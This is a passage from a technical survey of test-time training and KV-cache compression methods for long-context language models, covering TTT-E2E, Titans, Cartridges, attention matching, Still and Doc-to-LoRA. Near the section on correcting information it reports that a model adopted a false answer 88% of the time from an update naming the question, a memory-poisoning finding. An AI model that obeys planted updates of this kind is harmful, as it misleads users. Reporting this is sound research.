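To adjust $W_0$, the outer loop has to know how the starting weights affect losses that come several steps later. Two tokens are enough to show the difficulty. After the first token, the weights are $W_1 = W_0 - \eta\nabla\ell_1(W_0)$, and the gradient of the second token's loss with respect to $W_0$ is

$$\left(I - \eta\,\nabla^2 \ell_1(W_0)\right)\nabla \ell_2(W_1)$$

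The term $\nabla^2\ell_1$ is the gradient of a gradient. It measures how the first step would change if the starting weights were slightly different. Without it, training could still optimize the starting weights for good predictions after the steps, but it would treat the steps as fixed, so it could not optimize for weights from which a step on "Thursday" improves many later predictions.

### The full design

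The toy version takes one step per token, which is slow because each step can't start until the previous one finishes. It is also unstable because a single odd token can cause a huge step. The full method averages the gradient over 1K (1,024) tokens before each step, so a text of 128K tokens takes 128 steps.

With larger steps, the model's weights contain nothing from the current batch until the model reaches the end of it. Without attention, the model would again have access to only the previous token in that batch. TTT-E2E therefore uses sliding-window attention over 8K tokens. The window has to be at least as long as a batch so that the model can attend to any text it has not yet trained on.

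The steps change only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Updating the attention layers, embeddings or normalisation layers made the outer loop unstable. Restricting the steps to the last blocks lets the backward pass stop early. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed while the model reads, to protect what it learned in its main training. Tandon and colleagues made the MLPs throughout the network narrower to keep the total number of weights the same.

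When the model writes, it takes a step after every 1K tokens of its own output. A short answer therefore triggers no further updates.

### Loss on texts of up to 128K tokens

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 3 billion weights. Their main results come from a 3-billion-weight model, which they trained on 164 billion tokens, first on web pages in pieces of 8K tokens and then on a much smaller amount of text from books at the final context length. They compared it with a full-attention model and with several designs that use less compute, including a plain sliding window, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet.

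TTT-E2E had a slightly lower average loss than full attention on unseen books, and the gap stayed the same from 8K to 128K tokens. The plain sliding window and the recurrent designs fell further behind as the texts got longer. Their loss rose beyond 32K tokens, which Tandon and colleagues attribute to noisier training, because each batch contains fewer texts when the texts are longer. TTT-E2E was trained under the same conditions and didn't deteriorate.

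It was also 2.7 times faster than full attention at processing a 128K prompt on H100. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a blog post about the method, reports a 35-times speedup at 2 million tokens. But loss was measured only up to 128K, so these results don't show how well the model would predict at 2 million tokens. Full attention is also the slowest baseline. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash avoids most of its extra arithmetic while keeping the whole text in context.

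The improvement comes almost entirely from the updates and the training for them, rather than from the second MLP. At 760 million weights and 8K tokens, an ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.827. The modified network had a loss of 2.825 without updates and 2.805 with them. With updates, its perplexity was about 2% lower than the ordinary transformer's. The window covers all 8K tokens, so the updates helped even though the model could already attend to the whole text.

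The number of updated layers determines how much the model can store. In a 24-layer model, updating only the last one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as the text grew. Updating six layers was enough, and updating twelve gave about the same result.

Tandon and colleagues broke the loss down by position and found that TTT-E2E's average lead comes mostly from the early part of the text and is small near the end. The lead is already present in the first 1K tokens, before the model's first weight update. Up to that point, both models do the same calculations and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model with fixed weights needs weights that work at every position in a long text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to work until the next update.

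Full attention starts with a higher loss than TTT-E2E but nearly catches up as the text accumulates, so it gains more from the earlier text. The updates do carry useful information forward, because a plain sliding window falls behind without them. But an equal average loss doesn't show that the weights hold as much of the text as a cache does.

It is also uncertain whether the lead would hold in a large commercial model. It shrank as the models grew to 760 million weights and as the training data grew to 48 billion tokens, then roughly levelled off. Tandon and colleagues expect it to hold in production runs, but they tested only two sizes above 760 million. Switching to a newer tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, changed the lead by about 0.01, which is about half the total gain of 0.022 in the 8K test.

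### Recall fails outside the window

The same 3-billion-weight models took three needle tests from RULER, and here the updates were useless. These are the results for the easiest one, in which the model has to repeat a pass key hidden in the text:

| Text length | Share of text inside the window | Sliding window only | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
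| 16K | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32K | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64K | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128K | 6.25% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E's score is almost exactly the chance that the key lies in the last 8K tokens. The model practically never finds a key outside that window. On the other two tests, one hiding a number and the other a long random identifier, TTT-E2E scored 5% and 3% at 128K, compared with 86% and 64% for full attention. The recurrent designs did no better than TTT-E2E. A hybrid with full attention in every sixth layer did better at 32K, finding 88% of the pass keys, but it found only 21% at 128K.

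Saka is wrong, at least for these needle tests, to list TTT-E2E among the methods that report retrieval gains from training a model for its updates.

A model can match full attention's average loss and still fail this badly because the needle is a tiny part of the text. Suppose a pass key takes 10 tokens, and a model that has forgotten it gives each one a probability of 0.0001. Its loss on each of those tokens is 9.2, so forgetting the key adds about 92 to the total. Averaged over 131,072 tokens, that is 0.0007 per token, and Tandon and colleagues treat differences of 0.001 as too small to be significant. Giving every token in the text a 1% higher probability would lower the average loss by 0.01, about 14 times the increase from forgetting the key. Saka's tests on ordinary models showed the same mismatch between average loss and recall.

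The training probably explains the failure. Lack of space can't, because the updated MLPs in the 760-million-weight model contain 88 million numbers, far more than a pass key of about 10 tokens requires. The outer loop trains the starting weights to lower the loss on web pages and books, where random strings rarely recur, and each step averages the few tokens of the key with about a thousand others. Training on texts that require exact recall might produce different starting weights, but Tandon and colleagues did not try it.

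They attribute the failure to compression, which leaves out details that look irrelevant. NVIDIA compares the updated weights to a brain and retrieval from stored text to a notepad, and expects models to still need the notepad when details matter. It also claims an agent's productivity depends mostly on the brain. The experiments don't test this, since they measure next-token loss and needle retrieval but not performance on the questions or tasks people give agents.

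### What TTT-E2E costs to train and serve

The outer loop makes training slow. At 8K tokens, where about 95% of the training happens, TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long as full attention, though at 128K it was 1.2 times faster. The standard fast attention software does not support gradients of gradients, so training had to use slower code. Training also has to work backwards through every update. Storing the weights from each step would take too much memory, so it recomputes some of them.

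Tandon and colleagues propose writing new attention software or starting from a transformer already trained in the usual way. The second option would limit the slow training to a small final stage. If it works, the extra training time would be a minor obstacle, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it for many requests.

Serving the model may be the larger problem because, as with dynamic evaluation, each user needs a separate copy of the updated weights. These make up about 12% of the 760-million-weight model. The same share of Qwen3-8B would take 1.9 gigabytes per user, as much as its KV cache for 13,000 tokens. Adding the cache for an 8K window would bring the total to about a sixth of the 19.3 gigabytes that Qwen3-8B needs for a 131,072-token document. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache takes only 890 bytes per token, so 1.9 gigabytes would hold more than 2 million tokens,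 and that model can still look up details in the text.

### Memories with a training target in every layer

TTT-E2E computes one loss at the end of the network. An older family of methods gives each layer its own small network $g$, with weights $W$, and its own training target. The layer turns a token's vector $x$ into a key and a value, much as attention does. It then takes a gradient step on

$$\ell(W) = \left\| g(\theta_K x;\, W) - \theta_V x \right\|^2$$

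where $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ are learned matrices that stay fixed while the model reads. The step trains $g$ to return the value when it receives the key, so researchers call this key-value binding. If the key stands for the day of the meeting and the value for "Thursday", a later query that resembles the key should make $g$ return something close to "Thursday".

If $g$ is a single matrix, the layer becomes DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet. If the layer also computes every gradient at the starting weights instead of the current ones, it becomes linear attention.

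More complicated versions may also be closer to linear attention than they look. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) found behaviour that contradicts the idea that the network memorises key-value pairs. They show that a broad class of these layers can be rewritten as a learned form of linear attention, which can run in parallel without losing performance. In their account, the inner training gives the layer more capacity than ordinary linear attention but isn't a separate kind of memory.

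Tandon and colleagues directly compared key-value binding and next-token loss as targets for training the memory. At 8K tokens and 760 million weights, adding key-value binding to a sliding-window model lowered its loss from 2.827 to 2.818. Replacing the binding targets with next-token loss lowered it further, to 2.806. Most of TTT-E2E's gain in this test therefore came from training the memory on next-token prediction, the model's actual task.

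### Titans

The best-known member of the key-value family is Titans, from Google. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes the gradient as a measure of surprise. When the memory already returns nearly the right value for a key, the gradient is small and the memory barely changes, but an unexpected value causes a large change.

One surprising sentence may make the next few worth remembering even if they are not surprising themselves. Titans therefore carries part of each update over to the following tokens, and it also lets old content fade:

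$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $M$ is the memory's weights and $S$ is the running update. The model computes $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the text, so it can forget quickly when the subject changes. The running update is a form of momentum and the forgetting is a form of weight decay. Both are standard tools for training neural networks, applied here while the model reads.

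Behrouz and colleagues combined the memory with attention in three ways. In the first, attention reads what the memory returns alongside the current text. In the second, the memory and attention run side by side and a gate mixes their outputs. In the third, the memory is a layer of its own. The models had 170 to 760 million weights and were trained on 15 or 30 billion tokens.

Titans' needle results differ greatly from TTT-E2E's. At 16K tokens, the version in which attention reads from the memory scored 98%, 97% and 95% on three needle tests, while an earlier key-value method scored 88%, 4% and 0%. Tandon and colleagues describe Titans as similar in construction to a newer key-value method, but in their tests that method, with an 8K window, scored 43%, 43% and 34% at the same length. Fading, momentum and the way Titans feeds its memory into attention could explain part of the difference.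 The experiments also used different models and training data.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tested the method independently in *Titans Revisited*, but they had to rebuild it because Google had not published its code and the paper's description was ambiguous in places. Their version did not always beat established methods, which they attribute to dividing the input into chunks, but adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone. They tested it on filling in masked words, forecasting and recommendations, so they did not check the needle results.

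Behrouz and colleagues also report that a small Titans model beat GPT-4 on BABILong. Unlike the large models it was compared with, the Titans model had been trained for that benchmark. The result is decent evidence that a small memory can learn one kind of reasoning task, but it doesn't show that Titans would remember arbitrary documents better than GPT-4.

### Larger chunks and larger memories

Early key-value methods used the hardware badly. They updated the memory every 16 or 64 tokens, and the GPU often reached less than 5% of its peak speed. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, explain this with a short calculation. Multiplying a memory matrix of size $h \times h$ by a chunk of $b$ tokens takes $2h^2b$ operations, while the GPU has to move $2h^2 + 4hb$ bytes. The number of operations per byte is

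$$r = \frac{2h^2 b}{2h^2 + 4hb}$$

An H100 needs about 290 operations per byte to run at full speed. With $h = 1{,}024$ and chunks of 16 tokens, the ratio of operations to bytes is 15.5, so the GPU spends about 95% of its time waiting for memory. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the ratio is 410, which is enough for full speed. Decode has the same problem when a server handles only one request at a time.

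Zhang and colleagues therefore updated the memory once per chunk of 2,048 tokens or more, and reached up to 70% of peak speed on A100 GPUs. The memory ignores the order of tokens within a chunk, so the model also needs sliding-window attention. Large chunks make large memories practical, and the memory in their models took up as much as 40% of the weights, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier work. Larger memories gave lower loss, and the benefit grew with the length of the text.

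Language models using the method, with 760 million and 3 billion weights, were trained on 32K-token texts. They predicted late tokens better than DeltaNet and another recurrent design with the same window, and also retrieved more facts. With a simple memory of the same size, updating in large chunks did worse on text than updating after every token. The method did better only with a larger, nonlinear memory and a better optimiser. That optimiser slowed training of the 3-billion-weight model to 4,300 tokens per second, barely faster than the 4,100 reached with full attention.

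The method did much better on images. A model that read 48 pictures of an object and then drew it from new angles matched full attention in quality and processed the pictures in 1.4 seconds instead of 16.1. Zhang and colleagues note that such pictures repeat a lot of information, which a fixed memory can compress. A contract or a code repository has less repetition, and its exact wording often matters.

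Later work tries to recover the token order that is lost when a model updates its weights in large chunks. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a way to calculate the effect of token-by-token updates in parallel. Its model found over 90% of pass keys at eight times its training length, where the accuracy of the comparison methods collapsed. Finding a single pass key is the easiest kind of retrieval, but TTT-E2E could not do even that outside its window. A memory trained while reading can evidently hold some exact details with a suitable update rule.

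### Adding updates to existing models

Most of these designs require training a new model. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead turns part of an existing transformer into the memory. It updates the last matrix of the MLP, which converts internal activations into the MLP's output, and leaves attention unchanged.

The target for each token includes information about the tokens that follow it. In "moved from Monday to Thursday", the target at "to" includes some information about "Thursday". A learned filter decides how much each nearby token contributes. After each chunk, typically of 512 or 1,024 tokens, the method adds the product of activations and targets to the matrix. This requires no backward pass through the network, so it takes very little extra time or memory.

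If $z_j$ is the activation at an earlier token and $v_j$ its target, the output for a new activation $z$ is

$$W_0 z + \eta \sum_j (z_j \cdot z)\, v_j$$

The sum has the same form as linear attention without the normalisation, so the method adds a linear-attention memory to a matrix the model already has. Feng, Luo and colleagues prove that one update makes the right next token more likely when an earlier token comes up again, and that an update with a target based on the current token would not. The proof assumes that the other tokens in the text do not interfere on average, but such interference is what limits these memories in long documents.

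An existing model needs further training to use the updates. Feng, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the updates on about 35 billion tokens, and gave the same training to a copy without them. On RULER, the updated model scored 78.7% at 64K and 77.0% at 128K, compared with 74.3% and 74.8% for the copy. On Qwen3-14B, the largest language model they tried, the updates raised the score at 64K from 67.9% to 70.6%. YaRN, an established way of adjusting a model's positions for longer texts, alone raised it to 81.3%, and adding the updates brought it to 82.5%.

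These models keep full attention and the whole KV cache, so the gains are an addition to a long context and do not reduce its cost. The experiments most relevant to replacing a long context used new 4-billion-weight models, trained on 120 billion tokens in pieces of 8K:

| Model | RULER at 4K | RULER at 8K | RULER at 16K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full attention | 45.8% | 38.1% | 6.6% |
| Full attention with updates | 50.0% | 43.8% | 20.0% |
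| Sliding window | 14.8% | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| Sliding window with updates | 28.3% | 26.8% | 7.6% |

With a sliding window, the updates recovered 44% of the gap to full attention at 4K and 60% at 8K. This is much better than TTT-E2E's results and suggests that tying each token to the ones after it helps the memory keep details. But the models were weak to begin with. A finished Qwen3-4B scores above 90% at these lengths. At 16K, twice the training length, the sliding-window model gained almost nothing from the updates.

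Other recent experiments are not much larger. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) uses models with 124 million and 760 million weights that read 32K tokens. *Modular TTT* (2026) includes runs on 105 billion training tokens, but the texts are only 4,096 tokens long. These experiments are useful for comparing update rules, but they don't show whether any of the rules would work in a model of commercial size.

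### Improving the cache instead of replacing it

A model can also learn more from a text while keeping its cache. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, 2026) train a transformer to pause each time it fills a window of text. During this pause, which they call sleep, the model processes the window again one or more times and rewrites the stored keys and values, while its weights stay fixed. As in TTT-E2E, training backpropagates through the whole procedure, so the model learns to make the extra passes useful for later predictions.

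On unfamiliar code, a sleeping model with 1.2 billion weights and one extra pass needed 2.1 times less context to match the loss the ordinary model reached at 16K tokens. With three extra passes, it needed 2.4 times less. The gain grew as the text got longer. In the first window, the sleeping models did worse than the ordinary one, the reverse of TTT-E2E's pattern, so the improvement comes from better use of the text rather than better starting weights.

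Sleep saves no memory because the cache stays the same size, so it doesn't help a provider whose GPUs are full of users' caches. It also multiplies training computation by roughly the number of passes. Answering is only slightly slower. With a 128K prompt, decoding took less than 3% longer with one extra pass and 8% longer with three. For learning more from a long text, Sleep looks more promising than discarding the cache.

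### What happens to the updates afterwards

By default, none of these methods gives the model a memory that lasts from one text to the next. In-Place TTT resets its matrices to their original values at the end of each document, so one text does not affect the next. TTT-E2E likewise starts each new text from $W_0$. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a memory like that of Titans, prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test-time training" because learning typically does not carry over once the memory is cleared.

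A provider could save the updated weights and load them when the user returns, much as it saves a KV cache for prompt caching. But if the earlier text were edited, the model would still have to reread everything from the changed chunk onwards, because each TTT-E2E step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

Carrying the weights over from one document to the next is harder. The outer loop in TTT-E2E trains the starting weights for a single text of at most 128K tokens. This training gives no reason to expect the model to still work well after a hundred unrelated documents, or to remember the first one.

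## Compressing a document into a trained cache

When people query the same document for months, such as an annual report or a medical record, processing it from scratch for every question is wasteful. A provider could instead use much more computation on it once, in advance, and reuse the result.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) store the result as a small KV cache, which they call a cartridge. The model's weights don't change, so all users can still share one copy of them, unlike with dynamic evaluation. A cartridge of 2,048 entries for Qwen3-8B would take 302 megabytes, compared with 19.3 gigabytes for the ordinary cache of a 131,072-token document. The model attends to these entries as if they came from 2,048 tokens of text, though there may be no text that would produce them.

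### How the training works

Cartridges learn by context distillation: training makes a model without the document predict what it would predict with the document in context. In the terms of *Cartridges++* (2026), a later paper on the method, the teacher is the model with a passage in context, and the student is the same frozen model with the cartridge instead. Both predict every token of a conversation about the passage. The gap between their predictions is the KL divergence,

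$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. If the teacher gives "Thursday" 0.9 and "Monday" 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero only when the two agree. Training looks for the keys and values $Z$ that minimise the total:

$$\min_Z \sum_{(x,\,c)} \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i})\,\|\,p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

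Here $c$ is a passage, $x$ is a conversation about it, and $x_{<i}$ is the part of the conversation before token $i$.

The model writes these conversations itself, in a procedure called self-study:

1. The software picks a random passage, usually of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. It adds one of five kinds of instruction, which ask for a question, a summary, a restructuring of the facts, a practical use of them or something creative.
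3. The model writes an opening message, such as a question about the day of the meeting.
4. A second copy of the model, which has the passage but not the instruction, replies.

Tens of thousands of such exchanges make up the training data for one document. The instructions are generic, but using five kinds instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points on LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about fictional patient records.

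The starting point matters even more. A cartridge initialized with random numbers reached 29.9% on LongHealth, while one initialized with the ordinary cache of the document's first tokens reached 55.3%. In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) explains that training barely changes the keys and puts most of the compressed content into the values. When Diaz gave a LongHealth cartridge the keys of one trained on a different text, accuracy fell by at most 7 points, although the three models scored only 30–38% before the swap. The keys seem to work as addresses that the model can already use, and training from a random start has to produce these as well as the values.

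### Why training on the document itself does worse

Eyuboglu and colleagues tried a simpler method on the chip maker AMD's annual report, skipping the conversations and training the cartridge to predict the document's own text. The cartridge memorised the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but it did poorly on questions that required anything besides reciting it. Saka's attempts to train facts into the weights had the same weakness. Next-token training rewards the model for continuing the document, which users rarely ask for. Self-study instead turns the document into thousands of different texts that depend on the same facts.

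The distillation target helps too. MTOB tests translation from Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, using a grammar book. With the same synthetic conversations, distillation scored 33.5 and ordinary next-token training 24.9, measured by character overlap with a reference translation. Next-token training gives the student only the word the teacher sampled, while distillation's KL target also includes how likely the alternatives were. More training might close this gap, since both versions were still improving.

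The same recipe can train a LoRA adapter, but an adapter of the same size scored 4.5 points lower than a cartridge on MTOB. It also hurt performance on other tasks more. At about one gigabyte, the model scored 45.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU with the adapter and 54.3% with a cartridge.

### How much memory a cartridge saves

Cartridges matched the quality of reading the full text with, on average, 38.6 times less memory. The smaller caches also raised peak throughput 26.4 times when a server handled many users with different documents. The memory saving varied widely by task. With Llama-3B, cartridges used up to 10 times less memory on the records of ten patients and up to 100 times less on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers.

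I trust the lower figure more because LongHealth measures whether the answers are right, while the QASPER result measures the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. That kind of measure failed to reveal TTT-E2E's failures of recall. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) independently tested the original recipe on LongHealth with Llama-3.1-8B. Training raised accuracy from 48.7% to 59.2%, but no cartridge size met both Shepard's accuracy target and a tenfold saving.

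A cartridge can also cover a document that exceeds the context window, because self-study processes only short passages. Llama-8B has a window of 128,000 tokens, and the full Kalamang textbook has 484,000. With a cartridge trained on the whole book, the model scored 11.0 points higher than it did when reading the first 130,000 tokens, and it matched its score from reading a 60,000-token version from which the benchmark's makers had removed irrelevant material.

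Eyuboglu and colleagues describe this as extending the model's effective context length to 484,000 tokens. The cartridge stores useful material from the whole book, but the teacher never has more than about 4,000 tokens of the book in context, so no training conversation can require the model to connect two distant chapters.

### How many queries pay for the training

Training a good cartridge for Llama-8B takes about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or four GPU-hours. The fair comparison is with a server that has kept the document's ordinary cache, so that neither method repeats the prefill and the cartridge saves time only in decode. At 26.4 times the throughput, an hour of answering shrinks to 2.3 minutes. The training pays for itself once questions about the document would have kept a GPU busy for

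$$\frac{4}{1-1/26.4}\approx 4.2\ \text{hours}$$

We can convert this into a number of queries using the earlier figures for Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size. With 131,072-token contexts, a full 80-gigabyte GPU reads 24.4 gigabytes per output token, which takes an H100 about 7.3 milliseconds at its maximum memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second.

| Length of each answer | Queries needed to break even |
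|---:|---:|
| 100 tokens | 20,600 |
| 500 tokens | 4,100 |
| 5,000 tokens | 410 |

The size of the speedup barely changes the number of queries needed. If throughput rose only tenfold, the 500-token case would need 4,400 queries instead of 4,100. The number depends almost entirely on how much compute training takes and how long the answers are, so cartridges suit models that reason at length before answering.

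Real servers decode more slowly than this ideal, which lowers all three numbers. If the ordinary cache expires between questions, each question also requires a new prefill of roughly 12 seconds, and a cartridge breaks even after about 900 queries with 500-token answers. But if many people ask about the same document at once, they can share one ordinary cache, so a cartridge saves less.

A cartridge could therefore make sense for a company handbook, but not for a contract that someone uploads to ask three questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest training at night on idle GPUs, which makes the four hours of training cheaper but delays the result. Newer attention designs further weaken the case for cartridges. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's ordinary cache for 131,072 tokens takes 117 megabytes, less than half the size of the 2,048-entry cartridge for Qwen3-8B, and requires no training per document.

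### Matching attention without gradient descent

Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, replace the training with a calculation that takes seconds or minutes. They look at what a block of cached text contributes when a later token attends to it. One part is the block's output, the weighted average of its values. The other is how much attention the block attracts in competition with the rest of the context, which depends on its mass:

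$$\text{Mass}(q)=\sum_{j} e^{\,q\cdot k_j}$$

(This leaves out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$.) If a smaller block has the same output and mass as the original for every query $q$, replacing the original with it doesn't change the model's predictions, whatever text follows.

A smaller block can't match the mass with keys alone. When $q$ is zero, every entry contributes 1, so 50 entries have a mass of 50 and a single entry has a mass of 1. Attention matching therefore adds a bias to each remaining entry's score. An entry that stands in for 50 tokens could have a bias of $\log 50$, or about 3.9.

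The method collects sample queries by having the model repeat the document and sometimes answer a few questions about it. In the faster versions, it keeps the original keys that receive the most attention from those queries. It then finds the biases that best reproduce the attention mass and the new values that best reproduce the attention outputs. Both are least-squares problems, which standard linear algebra routines solve without gradient descent. Some attention heads need many more entries than others, so Zweiger and colleagues compute each head's share once per model.

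The method compressed Qwen3-4B's cache 50-fold on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens. It did better than cartridges in about a hundredth of the time, though longer training might have improved the cartridges. On 47 longer texts, averaging 42,000 tokens, the model scored 61.7% with 1% of its cache, 72.3% with the full cache and 17.0% without the text. Cartridges still did better on LongHealth at 100-fold compression, probably because gradient descent can find entries that don't reuse any original key.

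The stages of the fastest version take a total of 15 seconds for a 60,000-token text with Gemma-3-12B on one H200 GPU, about twice as long as an ordinary prefill. The most accurate version takes about 12 minutes, mostly to choose the keys. The fastest version is quick enough to compress an agent's history in the middle of a task, which current agents do by writing a summary. On LongHealth, summaries worked no better than giving the model no records at all.

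### Still: compaction in one forward pass

*Still*, a 2026 paper by O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues at the model-hosting company Baseten, goes further and trains a network to compress the cache. Each layer of the base model gets a small module with a fixed set of learned queries. These attend to the layer's full cache, and the module turns the results into new keys and values. Each new entry can combine information from any number of tokens.

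The modules for Qwen3-4B have about 50 million weights, 1% of the model's size. Their main training used 120,000 questions about financial, literary, legal and programming texts, with the same kind of KL target as cartridges. A provider has to train the modules once for each base model, and new documents then need no training.

O'Neill and colleagues timed a single request with a 64K-token document on an H200:

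| | Full cache | Still |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cache kept in memory | 9 GiB | 0.18 GiB |
| Time to first token | 3.1 s | 6.8 s |
| Output tokens per second | 104 | 96 |

Someone running one request gains nothing, because Still needs the full prefill and then adds 3.6 seconds. A busy server benefits from the smaller cache. By the same kind of estimate as for cartridges, about four 500-token answers would make up for the extra time, compared with thousands for a cartridge.

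Quality drops as documents get longer. On summaries of court cases, Still preserved 95% of the benefit of having the document when it was 8K tokens long and 59% when it was 128K. O'Neill and colleagues also report that Still is weak at finding exact details when it compresses text repeatedly.

That repeated mode matters most for text that has just arrived. The model reads a chunk, compresses it, and reads the next chunk with the compressed ones in context, so it never needs a full prefill. The retained cache keeps growing, but much more slowly than usual. With a compactor trained on 8K-token sequences, the model answered 51.0% of questions correctly at 32K tokens and 1.5% at 128K, which was worse than it did without any text. Training the compactor on 32K-token sequences raised the 128K score to 39.2%. So Still can compress text as it arrives, but only at lengths not too far beyond those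 it was trained on.

### Caches that work together

A company with 500 documents would want one cartridge per document, so that it could load only those relevant to a question. Eyuboglu and colleagues separately trained cartridges for companies' annual reports, then joined them in pairs. With a joined pair, the model predicted answers to questions about both companies better than with either cartridge alone, but joining larger numbers of cartridges causes problems.

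In *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert of Amazon separately trained a Qwen3-8B cartridge for each of 20 patient records. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded, but fell to 26.0% with all 20 loaded, where guessing would give 20%. A cartridge trained alone competes for attention only with the tokens of the conversation, so nothing in its training reduces the attention it draws when the question is about another patient.

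They fix this by loading other documents' cartridges as distractors in a quarter of the training examples. The model is still trained to match the answer it would give with the right passage, so the cartridges are trained not to interfere with each other. With all 20 loaded, the score rose to 77.8%, about a point below the score with only the right one loaded. For larger collections, the software keeps about 20 cartridges on the GPU at a time and swaps the others in from storage, since 1,000 cartridge entries take about 551 MiB during training.

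Shepard found that part of the problem has a simpler cause, which is that every cartridge includes its own entry for the marker that begins a text, while a normal context has only one. Joining eight cartridges lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, and deleting the seven extra entries recovered about half of that loss. Joining two lowered accuracy too little to measure, which fits Eyuboglu and colleagues' success with pairs.

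Hardalov and colleagues also measured how far different kinds of documents compress when the model has the right cartridge. The scores are percentages, and the columns give the compression ratio:

| Documents | Full text | 2× | 10× | 100× |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IT support notes | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| Stories and articles | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Patient records | 87.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
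| Financial reports | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.7 | 23.0 |

Accuracy on the patient records drops 6 points at twofold compression and only 4 more at 100-fold, so lack of space can't explain most of the loss. The training conversations probably miss some facts. Financial reports are different because their tables are full of numbers that can't be inferred from the rest of the text. On ten financial reports, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 64.7% when a larger model wrote the training questions, 20 at a time, and longer documents got more of them.

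Loading hundreds of cartridges at once is impractical, so Hardalov and colleagues used an ordinary text search to choose a few. On the patient records, this method matched the best result from retrieving text passages, with about 2,700 tokens in context instead of 9,900. On the IT support notes, retrieving text passages did slightly better, probably because the answers depend on exact wording.

### Adding and correcting information

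Cartridges at Scale is the least suited of these methods to handling new text. It trains the cartridges for a whole collection of documents together, and a document added later would need its own synthetic questions and probably some training alongside the existing cartridges.

Shepard tested the alternative, a single cartridge that keeps training as new records arrive. Training only on each new record took about 15 times less compute than starting again, but after 13 additions the cartridge was no better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the old training conversations preserved accuracy, but adding a record then took about half as much compute as retraining on the whole collection.

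It would take much less compute to leave the old memory unchanged and put a correction next to it in the context. Shepard tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions that combine two facts, all of which the model could answer from the corrected text. With an outdated text or its saved cache in context, the model used a single correction only about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time when the correction was among 511 other updates. The problem occurred with the outdated text as well as its cache, so compression isn't the cause. Newer models may well do better than this small one from 2024.

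An update's wording strongly affected whether the model used it. When the update repeated the question it answered, the model used it 93% of the time, and Shepard saw the same effect with cartridges. But the model also adopted a false answer 88% of the time when the update named the question, so anyone who can add updates to such a memory can control the model's answers.

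## Networks that write an adapter from a document in one pass

Training a good cartridge takes hours of GPU time per document, and more whenever the document changes. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, moves nearly all of that work into a single training run. It can then turn any new document into a LoRA adapter in under a second, and the language model uses the adapter to answer questions without the document in its prompt. The Still method does something similar for caches. Among proposals for fast weight updates, the hypernetwork approach comes closest to learning a text by reading it once.

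### How Doc-to-LoRA makes an adapter

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) presents the system that later work mostly extends or competes with. Its main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model with an 8K-token window.

The frozen model reads the document, and the hypernetwork receives the vectors of all tokens at every layer. For each layer, eight learned queries attend to these vectors, which reduces a text of any length to eight vectors. An output head turns each of the eight into one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, and the product $BA$ is a rank-8 correction to the last matrix of that layer's MLP, the same matrix that In-Place TTT updates. The hypernetwork has 309 million weights.

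The training target is the same KL divergence as for cartridges, but the training adjusts something else. A cartridge's training looks for the best cache for one document. Doc-to-LoRA's training looks for hypernetwork weights $\phi$ that produce good adapters for all the training documents:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x,\,y)}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

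Here $c$ is a document, $x$ a question about it, $y$ the answer the model gives with the document in context, and $H_\phi(c)$ the adapter. The training set has about 3.2 million passages, mostly from educational web pages, and the longest training sample has 2,344 tokens. Training took about five days on eight H200 GPUs, or about 960 GPU-hours. That is enough to train 240 cartridges at four GPU-hours each, although the cartridges were for a larger model.

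For longer documents, the hypernetwork makes a separate adapter for each chunk of up to 8K tokens. It then stacks the rows of the $A$ matrices and the columns of the $B$ matrices, which has the same effect as adding up the corrections:

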